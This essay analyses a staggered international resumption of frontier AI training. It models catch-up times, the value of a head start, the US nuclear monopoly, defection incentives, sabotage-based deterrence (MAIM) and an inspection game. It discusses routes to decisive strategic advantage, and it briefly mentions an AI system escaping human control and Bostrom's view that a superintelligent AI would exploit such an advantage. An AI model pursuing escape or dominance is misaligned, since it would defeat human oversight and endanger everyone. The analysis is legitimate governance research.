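A follower that depends on the leader's research is slow to overtake a halted leader, but it catches up quickly if it restarts after the leader does. A follower that does all its own research soon overtakes a halted leader, but never makes up the time it loses by restarting late. Evidence that China depends heavily on American models and methods would therefore reassure an American negotiator about letting China go first, but it should also lower the negotiator's estimate of how long an American head start would last.

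If the first state permanently halved diffusion by guarding its models and methods better, the gap at which the two speeds match would rise from six months to twelve. After an American head start, the gap would fall from 18 months to 14.7 in a year and then settle at twelve. Without a head start, it would eventually reach the same twelve months. Lasting secrecy is therefore worth more than a head start, because it adds six months permanently, while a head start adds 2.4 months after a year and almost nothing after two.

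This helps interpret Anthropic's forecast that the United States might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped distillation and closed the loopholes in its chip controls. If *a* is unchanged, a 12-month gap requires cutting diffusion by half, and a 24-month gap by three-quarters. Anthropic also expects China to have less compute, which would lower *a*, so smaller cuts would be enough. Anthropic's range is best read as optimistic because the company would profit from both policies.

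In the fuller model, the follower takes 12 months to catch a halted leader. Halving diffusion raises this to 14.9 months, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5. The simple equation gives 16.3 months for halved diffusion because it omits growth in the follower's compute.

If two states had equal research speeds (*v* = *a*) and no diffusion (δ = 0), the full head start would last indefinitely. A state that waited twelve months would still be twelve months behind ten years later, unless its rival slowed down or ran out of improvements to make. If the two states learned from each other at the rate assumed for China, the head start would halve every 5.2 months. Close rivals could therefore lose the most from a late restart when both keep their work secret.

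#### After a long halt

A longer halt would also let the follower catch up faster, because both states may keep adding chips during it. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, slightly faster than the present worldwide rate. The gap between the states stays the same during the halt, but the follower's own research would run faster if it restarted. If the leader stayed halted, the follower could catch up in 8.6 months after a one-year mutual pause, or in 5.7 months after a two-year pause.

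A follower with a twelve-month head start after a two-year halt would therefore pass its rival in under six months. It would spend the rest of the head start in front, advancing only through its own research. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months even at the start of the halt. If a treaty set the length of the head start from the catch-up time at the start of the halt, that length would be wrong by the end.

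### Which observations would count against the model

The simple equation does badly in a rough test against the recent past. The Chinese lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024. With *a* at 0.20 and δ at 0.13, it should have been almost nine months by January 2025. But DeepSeek's R1 came within about three index points of the American frontier that month, or less than three months of progress at the rate since late 2024. By November the gap was back to nine points, or nearly eight months. The equation can't produce a gap that falls below its resting level and then rebounds if the speeds are fixed.

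The irregular timing of releases accounts for some of this. Reasoning models also sped up the American frontier from September 2024, so *v* was not constant. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced in a roughly straight line since then, which makes a constant *v* more defensible for 2025 onwards. But one new type of model was enough to change *v*, and a restart after years of accumulated research could well produce another.

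The American campaign against distillation will be a better test. If it halves diffusion overall, the lag should rise from six months to about nine within a year and almost eleven within two. If the lag stays near six months even though Chinese companies have really lost access to American models, either distillation contributed little or they found a substitute. The test needs the full two years because current estimates of the lag range from four to nine months, so a rise to nine would still fall within that range.

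Chinese models could also take the lead on broad, unseen tests while American companies were still advancing at full speed. In the equation, a follower whose own research is slower than the leader's can never take the lead, so this would mean that *a* had matched or exceeded *v*, at least for a while, and that a waiting China would keep any head start it was given. Leading on a few benchmarks would not be enough to show this, since Kimi K3 has already done that.

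A subtler sign would be Chinese companies improving just as fast when they are two months behind as when they are eight months behind. That would mean they are not relying on a stock of American advances that runs low. Analysts could check this by plotting the companies' progress in each period against the gap at the start of that period. The slope would be a direct estimate of δ, which is so far based on a guess about what would happen if America stopped.

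The equation is least reliable for very wide gaps. For a state 18 months behind, it predicts a restart at 2.6 times the leader's normal pace, which no country has been observed to sustain. The waiting state would need enough chips and skilled staff to absorb everything it had missed, and Meta's struggles suggest that chips alone are not enough. If it could manage at most 1.5 times the normal pace, it would still be twelve months behind after a year, instead of the predicted 8.4, with half of the extra twelve months remaining. AI-assisted research could slow the recovery further by speeding up the leader while the waiting state was catching up.

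## What a temporary lead is worth

A government whose AI is better than its rival's can sell it, build weapons with it, or try to use it to put the rival permanently out of contention. These three prizes require leads of very different lengths. For each, what counts is how long the government has a working product or weapon that its rival lacks, and this can differ from its lead in AI models:

usable lead = lead in models + rival's adoption time − own adoption time

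Suppose the first state is 12 months ahead of its rival and both need 18 months to turn a new model into a working weapon. The first state then gets the weapon 12 months before its rival. If the first state needs 30 months and its rival only 18, both states get the weapon at the same time.

### Income, military power and dominance

A company starts earning money from a better model the day it goes on sale, so even a lead of a few weeks earns something. By the earlier rough estimate, a year without foreign competition would bring OpenAI and Anthropic about $50 billion in extra sales. Faster growth across the economy would be worth much more. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries began to grow faster than the rest of the world. If AI added three percentage points to annual growth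 in an economy the size of America's, about $30 trillion, starting a year early would be worth some $900 billion a year until the rival caught up. That assumes businesses would use the new models within the year, which is doubtful.

Military uses can come sooner. Anthropic argues that a government could field a new ability in autonomous targeting, drone coordination or hacking in "weeks, not years". This is most plausible for hacking, where the weapon is software. After Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The first government with such a model could exploit similar flaws in its rival's systems or repair its own, and a lead of two or three months might be enough for either. The opportunity to attack shrinks as people repair the flaws, and repairs to widely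 used software protect the rival too. Manufactured weapons need a lead of a year or more, and many would arrive after the waiting state had restarted training.

A decisive advantage has to last until rivals can no longer undo the result. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale asks how long someone would need to control the AI for any proposed route to such an advantage to succeed. Disabling a rival's weapons through a cyberattack might take days, if it worked at all, while outgrowing the rival's economy would take decades at ordinary growth rates.

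The first state can't win all three prizes in full. Its companies must sell their best models abroad to earn the most money, but rivals can learn from those models, so the state must keep them to itself if it wants to dominate.

### The case that a short lead could be decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the original argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*: if AI goes quickly from human ability to far beyond it, an ordinary lead could become an overwhelming one. As Katja Grace summarises it in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the leading project in past technological races was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If the AI transition took decades, many projects would go through it side by side, but if it took a week, the leader would probably finish before anyone else started.

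In Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objects that the rest of the world usually out-researches any small group with a new technology. A team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. This objection is much weaker for a large state. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so it would match everyone else combined if its output tripled while theirs stayed the same. Christiano later agreed that a major power could plausibly pull far enough ahead to win a war easily.

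AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2019) extends Bostrom's argument to slower transitions. Kokotajlo guessed that a 30-year technological lead would have been enough for world domination during or after the Industrial Revolution. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would give the same advantage.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he withdrew the argument because faster progress also shrinks leads. Suppose a company is three years ahead when everyone starts to innovate ten times faster, mostly with ideas available to all. Its rivals can now cover the same distance in about four months, so the company's lead has shrunk tenfold, as has the lead it needs for domination.

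A staggered resumption would partly restore the original argument. The treaty fixes the head start in calendar months, and the waiting state may not use new ideas for frontier training until the head start ends. A twelve-month head start therefore lasts twelve months however fast the field moves, as long as nobody cheats or steals the models. If the first state progressed 30 times faster than normal, it would gain 30 years of normal progress in that time, which would be decisive by Kokotajlo's rule. But the 30-year figure is only a guess, and no country dominated the world during the Industrial Revolution, because several advanced countries kept one another in check.

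#### Outgrowing everyone else

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines a route to domination that needs no war. Once AI systems and robots can do all work, a country can spend its output on making more workers, so larger economies grow faster. In the simplest version, output at time *t* is

Y(t) = Y<sub>0</sub> / (1 − kY<sub>0</sub>t)

where Y<sub>0</sub> is the starting output and k is a constant. If one economy starts out twice as large as another, it will have grown fivefold by the time the smaller one has grown by two-thirds. It is then six times as large.

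Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world, because countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc. A single country would need more than half of world output to outgrow a bloc of all the others. Forethought notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would put the United States at about 70%.

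Twelve months is a short time for such a rise. Forethought estimates that the number of factories and machines would double about once a year after AI reached human level. If American output doubled at that rate and output in the rest of the world stayed flat, the American share would rise from 25% to 40% in a year and pass half after 19 months. If American output doubled every six months, its share would pass half in under ten months. Forethought now considers faster doubling more plausible than it did at first, because AI may already be far beyond human level when the industrial expansion starts. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so they could skip this stage if they acted as a bloc.

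The leader would also have to stop others from copying its technology. American companies would compete to sell AI services to foreign factories, which would then build many of the new machines. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a concerted effort to block such copying. One commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects few leaks even without much effort, because AI systems would do the research and no human would know the secrets. The commenter thinks even a small country could then succeed with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Those conditions would be hard to meet, because its rivals would have strong reasons to do both.

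#### Anthropic's more modest claim

Anthropic's essay calls a lead of 12 to 24 months "enormously advantageous" without claiming that it would settle the contest. Better AI would speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, and democracies would have time to set the rules for the technology. But Anthropic also says the contest has no finish line. If so, a lead is worth little unless the leader can keep renewing it. Anthropic would also profit from the policies it recommends, which include promoting exports of American AI. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, goes much further and predicts that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage.

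#### The premises

*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that the case for getting there first combines several premises that should be examined separately. The most basic is that some possible AI system would give a superpower a decisive advantage. For a staggered resumption, four more have to hold. The first state must build that system while it is ahead, its rivals must be unable to copy or counter it in time, its government must keep control of the system, and the government must be willing to use it against its rivals. If each of the five premises had a 60% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 8%. The 60% is only an illustration, but it shows that someone can doubt every premise and still see a risk that no government would ignore.

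### Whether adoption, deterrence or rivals would blunt the lead

#### Slow adoption

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has argued from the history of industrial revolutions that countries rise more by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies than by inventing them first. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a related argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society. AI may discover drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention.

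Slow adoption is a good reason to expect modest commercial gains during a one-year head start. The lead still has value if both countries adopt AI equally slowly, because the country that resumes training first gets each benefit earlier. The lead disappears only if the waiting state adopts AI faster, and Anthropic concedes that China could offset weaker models in this way. Slow adoption also gives the waiting state more warning of what is coming.

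The argument is weakest where an AI company or an intelligence agency can use a new model by itself, as in hacking or AI research, because no hospital or factory has to change how it works first. Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously, but they see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote. This is evidence that very rapid progress may not come soon, but it is much less informative about what a state could do with such progress if it came.

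#### Nuclear deterrence

A state can refuse a rival's terms if enough of its own nuclear weapons would survive an attack. In Luisa Rodriguez's summary of an interview with them, two specialists give their reasons for thinking AI is unlikely to change this soon. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and nobody can rehearse a first strike against the real target. Even a 95% effective strike against 600 warheads would be a huge gamble, because 30 would survive. The specialists thought the most plausible weak point was the digital networks that connect leaders to their weapons.

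Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, expects that sufficiently strong AI could upend deterrence, perhaps through drone swarms, cyberweapons or something nobody has yet imagined. Nobody can rule this out, but the leader would have to become nearly certain that its new weapon worked before its lead ran out. A one-year lead is unlikely to be enough at the normal pace of progress, but it might be if thirty years of progress were compressed into that year.

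Deterrence also works only against actions that a government would risk nuclear war to prevent. China would probably not launch missiles because American companies had won its export markets or because American hackers had stolen its secrets. The economic route to domination is worrying because there may be no single moment at which a threat of retaliation is believable.

#### Rivals' responses

The waiting state could use the whole head start to repair its networks, disperse its weapons and seek allies. It could also try to sabotage the first state's data centres. If the United States went first and tried to outgrow everyone else, the other countries would start with three-quarters of world output and strong reasons to trade with one another. These responses are a strong protection against a slow bid for dominance, but a weak one if the decisive part takes weeks, because governments can't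 build missiles or negotiate alliances that fast.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest historical case is the period when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates it from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet one on 29 August 1949, a little over four years.

#### How long people expected it to last

Most American forecasts put the first Soviet atomic bomb far too late. Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, predicted it would take 20 years, and President Harry Truman thought the Soviet Union would never build one, according to War on the Rocks. The CIA was closer, but its forecasts became less accurate as the test approached. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that in October 1946, analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, they considered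 mid-1953, five years away, the most probable date. The test came 14 months later, five days after a report with the same forecast went out.

The analysts overestimated how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb, mainly because they were too confident that a uranium shortage would delay it. The Soviet Union lacked high-grade ore, and Western governments had restricted exports of the equipment needed to process it. The analysts also assumed that the Soviet programme would take about as long as the American one, though the Soviets had help from spies and German scientists and knew from the start that a bomb could work.

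The analysts had evidence that their estimate was wrong. By early 1947, a source in an East German factory was reporting shipments of 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which is used to extract uranium metal. The United States produced three to five tons of calcium a year. The East German shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, far more than the known Soviet ore reserves could support, but the analysts trusted the geological surveys instead. Anyone who forecasts China's progress mainly from its shortage of chips could make the same mistake, especially when estimates of how many chips are smuggled vary more than fivefold.

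#### What the United States did with it

For most of the monopoly, the United States had very few bombs. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a scholarly chapter on the period, gives the stockpile for each year:

| Year | American nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

Until mid-1948, only about 30 to 35 American aircraft could carry atomic bombs. A crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay ordered a simulated attack after taking over the bomber force in late 1948, no crew hit its target. American planners expected to retreat from continental Europe at the start of a war because they thought the Soviet army could overrun it in about six months. They planned to then bomb Soviet industry while the United States mobilised, and they did not expect atomic bombs alone to win the war.

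Some people wanted to attack anyway. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* says the mathematician John von Neumann favoured striking in 1947, and describes this as a way to "automatically win". With 13 bombs and about 30 suitable aircraft, the United States would have been far from certain of victory. Making the lead usable took about as long as the lead lasted. By 1949 the arsenal was 13 times as large, but the monopoly was ending.

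The American nuclear monopoly probably made Soviet leaders more careful. In June 1948 they blocked the land routes to West Berlin, hoping to stop the creation of a West German state. They left the Western airlift largely alone, although jamming its radars could have seriously weakened it, and they lifted the blockade in 1949 without getting what they wanted. The chapter attributes part of this caution to fear of American bombs but acknowledges little direct evidence of how that fear affected decisions during the crisis.

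The limits of this influence are clearer. American bombs did not prevent the blockade, and they pushed Stalin to turn his own programme into a crash effort as soon as the war ended. After the Soviet test, he said that if it had come a year or 18 months later, the bomb might have been used on his country. The next American lead was even shorter. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

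#### How far the case carries over

The US lead over the Soviet Union in atomic weapons is good evidence that a lead of about four years need not be decisive against a large military power, even in a technology that destructive. A state that waited today would also start from a stronger position than the Soviet Union did, because the United States and China both already have nuclear weapons.

Two differences make AI more dangerous. AI can speed up its own development, as atomic bombs could not, so the leader might turn a short head start into far more than four years' worth of progress. A company can also copy a finished model onto thousands of chips in hours, while the United States needed years to build up its arsenal. The American decision not to strike is poor evidence of how another government would behave, or how the American government would behave with a weapon it expected to work.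 Bostrom thought that a superintelligent AI with a decisive advantage would be more likely to use that advantage than a group of humans would.

### The costs of going first

The first state to resume training faces each new danger before anyone has experience with it. If an AI agent shut down a power grid or leaked military secrets, the damage would fall mostly on the country that had deployed it, and a state that had waited could learn from the accident before resuming its own training. Waiting would not protect that state if an AI system escaped human control and harmed the whole world.

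A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let going first raise the chance of a prize worth V by p, and the chance of a catastrophe costing D by q. Going first is then worthwhile only if

pV > qD

If the catastrophe is ten times as bad as the prize is good, an extra 0.5% chance of catastrophe cancels out an extra 5% chance of the prize. Nobody can estimate the risk from advanced AI to within half a percentage point, so a government can't be confident that the gamble is good, even when the prize is enormous.

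Greater care reduces the risk but also shortens the lead. A state that spends four months of a twelve-month head start on safety tests has eight months left for progress. If AI is speeding up its own development, those four months might have brought more progress than the other eight. A state is therefore most tempted to skip the tests when AI is advancing fastest, which is also when the tests matter most.

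Anthropic argues that a large lead makes it easier to be cautious and that a close race makes companies release models too early. It reports that in 2025 only three of 13 top Chinese AI companies had published any results from safety evaluations. This is a reasonable argument for letting the more careful country go first. But a treaty that held back China would not stop OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from racing one another, so they would not necessarily use an American head start for safety work.

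The first state also pays for discoveries that others can copy. Forethought notes that when OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, the announcement and a single graph made it much easier for others to build similar systems. The follower can skip the failed experiments. If the first state publishes its safety methods, both countries benefit, though only the first paid for them. The follower also gets cheaper AI, because costs keep falling while it waits.

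A state does better by coming second when progress is too slow for the lead to become decisive, the leader's methods spread quickly, and accidents mainly harm whoever goes first. A government that mainly wants better medicine and higher productivity might gain by waiting a year and then spending heavily on adoption. That no longer holds if the leader could use its lead to stop the other state from ever catching up.

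### Lead length and speed of progress

The grid multiplies the lead in calendar time by the first state's average pace during that time. Each cell gives the lead in normal progress and a judgement of what resuming early would be worth.

| Calendar lead | Normal pace | 3 times normal | 10 times normal | 30 times normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months: little | 9 months: little | 2.5 years: much | 7.5 years: much |
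| 6 months | 6 months: little | 18 months: much | 5 years: much | 15 years: possibly everything |
| 12 months | 1 year: little | 3 years: much | 10 years: possibly everything | 30 years: possibly everything |
| 24 months | 2 years: much | 6 years: much | 20 years: possibly everything | 60 years: possibly everything |

The boundaries are rough. China was 14 months behind in May 2024 without any visible shift in the balance of power, so leads below about 18 months count as "little". The four-year nuclear monopoly counts as "much" because it brought influence but not domination. "Possibly everything" starts at ten years, well short of Kokotajlo's 30, because nobody has tested where the true threshold is. A model that is exceptionally good at hacking could make even a three-month lead at the normal pace worth more than its rating in the grid.

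The speeds in the two right-hand columns require AI to take over most AI research. Davidson and Houlden estimate that even an intelligence explosion would probably not sustain those speeds for a year. At ten times the normal pace, cutting the head start from twelve months to three would reduce the lead from ten years of normal progress to two and a half. At 30 times the normal pace, a three-month head start would still be worth seven and a half years of normal progress, almost twice as long as the nuclear monopoly lasted.

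## Whether the waiting state would defect

A government that has to wait can estimate the value of its rival's head start as well as the rival can. It will weigh that value against what it would lose by breaking the agreement.

### What the waiting state can do

The waiting state can comply, withdraw openly, train in secret or sabotage the first state's programme. Each of the last three options changes a different term in the earlier formula for the lead, g + pH − d.

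| Option | Effect on the lead | Main cost to the waiting state |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | None | The lead itself, and whatever the first state does with it |
| Withdraw openly | Shortens the head start (H) | The agreement ends, and trade, chip supplies and access to models may end with it |
| Train in secret | Adds to the progress made while waiting (d) | Penalties if inspectors find out |
| Sabotage | Slows the first state (p) | Retaliation, and possibly war |

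Open withdrawal lets a state use all its chips, and it breaks no rule if the state gives proper notice. But the notice warns the first state, which might skip safety tests to get the most out of the remaining months. A country that depends on imported chips could lose more from a supply cut than it gained by restarting early.

Secret training gives no such warning, but a state can hide only a limited number of chips. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute doubles research speed, so a hidden programme with 1% of a country's chips would do its own research at about a tenth of the usual speed. That might be enough to keep a team in practice and to test methods the first state had published. How much a government can hide depends partly on how well inspectors counted its chips at the start, and smuggling would make chips especially hard to count in China. In the United States, the chips belong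 to private companies with thousands of employees who might reveal a secret programme.

A government can also combine these options, for instance by obeying the training ban while its hackers slow the first state down.

### The commitment problem

The first state would face what political scientists call a commitment problem. If it promised to share the benefits of its new systems and to let its rival restart on time, it would have to keep that promise when it was strongest and had least to fear from breaking it.

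Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why governments fight when both sides could avoid the losses of a war by agreeing on a settlement beforehand. In one of his models, a state's chance of winning a war is about to rise. It would like to promise that its demands will stay moderate, but once it is stronger it will gain by asking for more, and no court can hold it to the promise. Its rival foresees this and may attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

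In this model, both states judge each other's strength and motives correctly. The weakening state still fears "the peace it will have to accept", as Fearon puts it, even if it does not expect an invasion. After a staggered resumption, that peace might include worse terms of trade or concessions in a territorial dispute. It might also include a later restart date for the waiting state, because the first state could by then be strong enough to refuse the date it had agreed to. A pledge never to attack would not prevent any of these losses.

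Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift in power has to be. Let s be the fall in the weakening state's chance of winning, and f the fraction of the disputed value that fighting would destroy. If both states care about the future almost as much as the present, the weakening state prefers to fight when

s(1 − f) > f

If a war would destroy 20% of the value at stake, the state fights when it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 25 percentage points. If a war would destroy half or more, no expected fall is large enough to make the state fight, because its chance of winning cannot fall by more than 100 points. A nuclear war would destroy far more than half, which is a good reason to think that neither China nor the United States would start a major war over a restart date.

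Breaking a treaty does a state much less harm than fighting a war. Powell shows that the same logic applies to any act that secures a share of what is at stake but also brings losses, including coups and civil wars. Suppose a state could secure its present position by training early, and would lose 5% of the total value through sanctions and lost trust. By the same formula, it would defect once it expected to lose more than about five percentage points by waiting. Nuclear weapons therefore do much more to prevent war than to prevent cheating.

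The shift must also be rapid. If power shifts in small steps, the rising state can offset each one with a concession, but it may have no concession large enough to offset a big, sudden shift. AI that speeds up its own development could cause such a shift. But Powell's formula assumes that the shift is permanent. If the waiting state expects to recover most of the power it lost within a year or two of restarting, it has much less reason to act.

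#### Why good intentions are hard to prove

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It identifies two obstacles. Good behaviour today is weak evidence of how a government would behave once nobody could stop it, and a penalty that seems heavy today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. Governments also change, so even if Chinese leaders trusted the American president who signed the treaty, a different one might be in office when China was due to restart.

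A promise from the government alone may not be enough either. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts saw AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system. It found that the analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A waiting China would probably view OpenAI's progress the same way, whatever the company's actual relations with Washington.

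Waiting is easier for a state that doubts that AI can bring a decisive advantage, that its rival is close to one, or that its rival would use it. Patell and Guest argue that even partial reassurance could keep a government with such doubts from taking extreme measures. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* is more pessimistic. It applies Fearon's theory to the period before one state builds superintelligence, and finds a significant risk of war, mostly because of the commitment problem.

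In a crisis, the same uncertainty could make matters worse. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that governments can count missiles but cannot reliably measure AI capabilities, so each side could overestimate its own chances. Even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make leaders quicker to use force. They also think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If so, an agreement that put China second might create the determination it was meant to restrain.

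### Deterrence by sabotage

The waiting state could reduce the lead through sabotage, without training anything itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that major powers may soon deter one another by threatening sabotage, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. AI projects are vulnerable to cyberattacks and other interference, so a state that knows its rivals could disable a threatening project has a reason not to start one. The paper describes MAIM as a situation states may end up in anyway, and says it is not calling for attacks on anyone's facilities.

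Such deterrence is stable only if each state can see what its rivals are building and disrupt it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers both likely while frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but warns that this could change. It also notes that security has to be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models, yet poor enough for rival governments to watch and interfere. If the first state guarded its models well, it would keep its lead for longer, but the waiting state would be less able to stop it.

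MIRI's *Refining MAIM* gives reasons to doubt that threatening sabotage would work. States have not agreed which projects would justify sabotage, and they could not easily tell whether a rival had crossed an agreed limit. It is also unclear whether sabotage could stop progress or only delay it. A treaty with inspectors would make monitoring easier, but a staggered treaty would make the limit harder to define. It would allow the first state to train during its head start, so the parties would have to agree on how much progress was too much.

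*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem (2025)*, a commentary in AI Frontiers, raises the related objection that countries would find it harder to observe one another's progress than the MAIM proposal assumes. Satellite images can show a new data centre, but not a better algorithm running in an old one. This difficulty matters most if AI is automating AI research. If the decisive progress took two weeks, the waiting state might learn of it too late.

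Deterrence also depends on the first state knowing it is being deterred. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that MAIM works only if leaders already believe in it. A government that has never taken the threat seriously could accidentally provoke an attack, which could escalate towards nuclear war. They also expect this deterrence to be temporary, because hardware and algorithms keep improving.

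In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to critics by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They expect governments to consider sabotage whether or not anyone approves, and think the sensible response is to make the threats more predictable. Their forecast is plausible, but it is a weak reason to rely on sabotage because it does not show that an attack would slow the first state enough to matter.

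Still, the option of sabotage could make a state more willing to wait. A government that could halt its rival's programme in month nine has less reason to break the agreement in month one. The effect reverses if the waiting state expects to lose that ability, for instance because the first state will use its new AI systems to secure its own networks. The waiting state would then have to sabotage the programme early or lose the chance to do so.

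### Gan's agreement game

Gan uses a game to work out when two states would both keep to a pause. Each can pause or advance, and each receives one of four payoffs:

| What happens | Payoff to the state |
|---|---|
| Both pause (cooperation) | 2.5 |
| It advances in secret and the rival does not respond (unanswered breakout) | 3.2 |
| Both advance (contested race) | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

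Gan uses invented values for illustration. Gan assigns 1 to a state's survival and another 4 to full control over AI. The two states share control equally unless only one advances. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each state's payoff is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 0.5 × 4) − 0.2 = 2.5. Gan says that no evidence guides the choice of 1 and 4.

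Without inspections, both states would advance, because advancing gives a state a payoff of 3.2 instead of 2.5 if its rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if its rival advances. Both end up with 1.0, although both would have preferred the 2.5 they would get if both paused.

Inspections change this if they find a secret programme soon enough. Gan calls the time available the response window. If the follower breaks out, the window equals its catch-up time. If inspectors report the programme within the window, the other state restarts, and the cheating state's payoff is 1.0 instead of 3.2. The threat to restart is believable because the other state gets a higher payoff from racing than from waiting.

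Let m be the average number of findings per month that inspectors would make about a secret programme, and w the response window in months. The programme escapes notice for the whole window with probability e<sup>−mw</sup>. Compliance is the better choice if

2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2e<sup>−mw</sup>

The deterrence condition requires at least a 32% chance of detection within the window, or mw of at least 0.383. The participation condition requires that monitoring not reduce a state's payoff by more than cooperation raises it. In the example, monitoring reduces each state's payoff by 27m, and cooperation yields 1.5 more than a race, so m can be at most 0.056.

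Both conditions can hold only if the window is long enough. The shortest workable one, the critical window, is

critical window = 27 × ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / (C − R)

where C is the payoff for cooperation, T for an unanswered breakout and R for a race. With Gan's values, it is 6.9 months. If the window is any shorter, inspections good enough to deter cheating cost more than the agreement is worth.

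The follower starts with a 12-month window, so an agreement is possible. But the window shrinks as both states add chips during the pause. After 18.9 months, it falls below 6.9 months, and from then on the agreement has no support, even though neither state has cheated and the gap between them is unchanged.

That date depends heavily on the assumptions. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8, and if monitoring cost twice as much, cooperation could never start. A leader that needed two months to restart after an alarm would bring the date forward to month 10.9. At the original monitoring cost, the window would be too short from the first day if the follower had as much compute as the leader.

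Even a successful agreement in this game leaves considerable risk. A 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a state that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of going undetected. Gan also assumes that overtaking a halted leader is valuable in itself. In the full simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level of AI first. If reaching that level first were all that mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

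#### What changes when one state must go second

Gan assumes that cooperation leaves the two states with equal control, but a state that has agreed to restart second would expect less than half. The calculation below, which is not Gan's, applies Gan's formulas to that case.

If the waiting state expects 40% of control under the agreement instead of 50%, its payoff for cooperating falls from 2.5 to 0.9 × (1 + 0.4 × 4) − 0.2 = 2.14. Its other payoffs stay the same, because a state that broke out now would not be bound by the agreed order. The critical window rises to about 15.6 months, but only 12 months are available, so cooperation fails from the start. Inspections strict enough to deter the waiting state would reduce its payoff by 1.48, but the agreement now gives it only 1.14 more than a race would.

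| Expected share under the agreement | Payoff for cooperating | Critical window | When support ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.50 | 6.9 months | Month 18.9 |
| 45% | 2.32 | 10.4 months | About month 5 |
| 40% | 2.14 | 15.6 months | Never starts |

Support disappears when the waiting state's share falls to about 43%, so in this example it could give up only seven percentage points. Halving the monitoring cost would reduce the critical window for a 40% share to 7.8 months, and cooperation could then last until about month 15. The first state could also cover the waiting state's shortfall, though only barely, because its own payoff has risen.

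The result depends on what the waiting state expects from an immediate race. If it expected to get only 40% from racing immediately too, it would have less reason to prefer that. Gan calculates a critical window of 11.2 months in this case. Cooperation can start, but support for it ends after 2.9 months.

Nobody knows how many percentage points the follower would lose from a rival's head start. The loss might be too small to matter if the follower recovered most of the lost ground within a year, but it could be far more than ten points if AI research accelerated sharply during the head start.

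### After the first state restarts

In Gan's game, both states are halted. The 40% calculation therefore applies best to the last months of the halt, when the waiting state knows it will go second and its rival has not yet started. Once the first state resumes training, the incentives change in two ways.

The waiting state would gain less by defecting because its rival is no longer standing still. A follower that was six months behind and resumed its old pace would only keep the gap from growing. At best, it could get something like a contested race, worth 1.0, rather than an unanswered breakout, worth 3.2.

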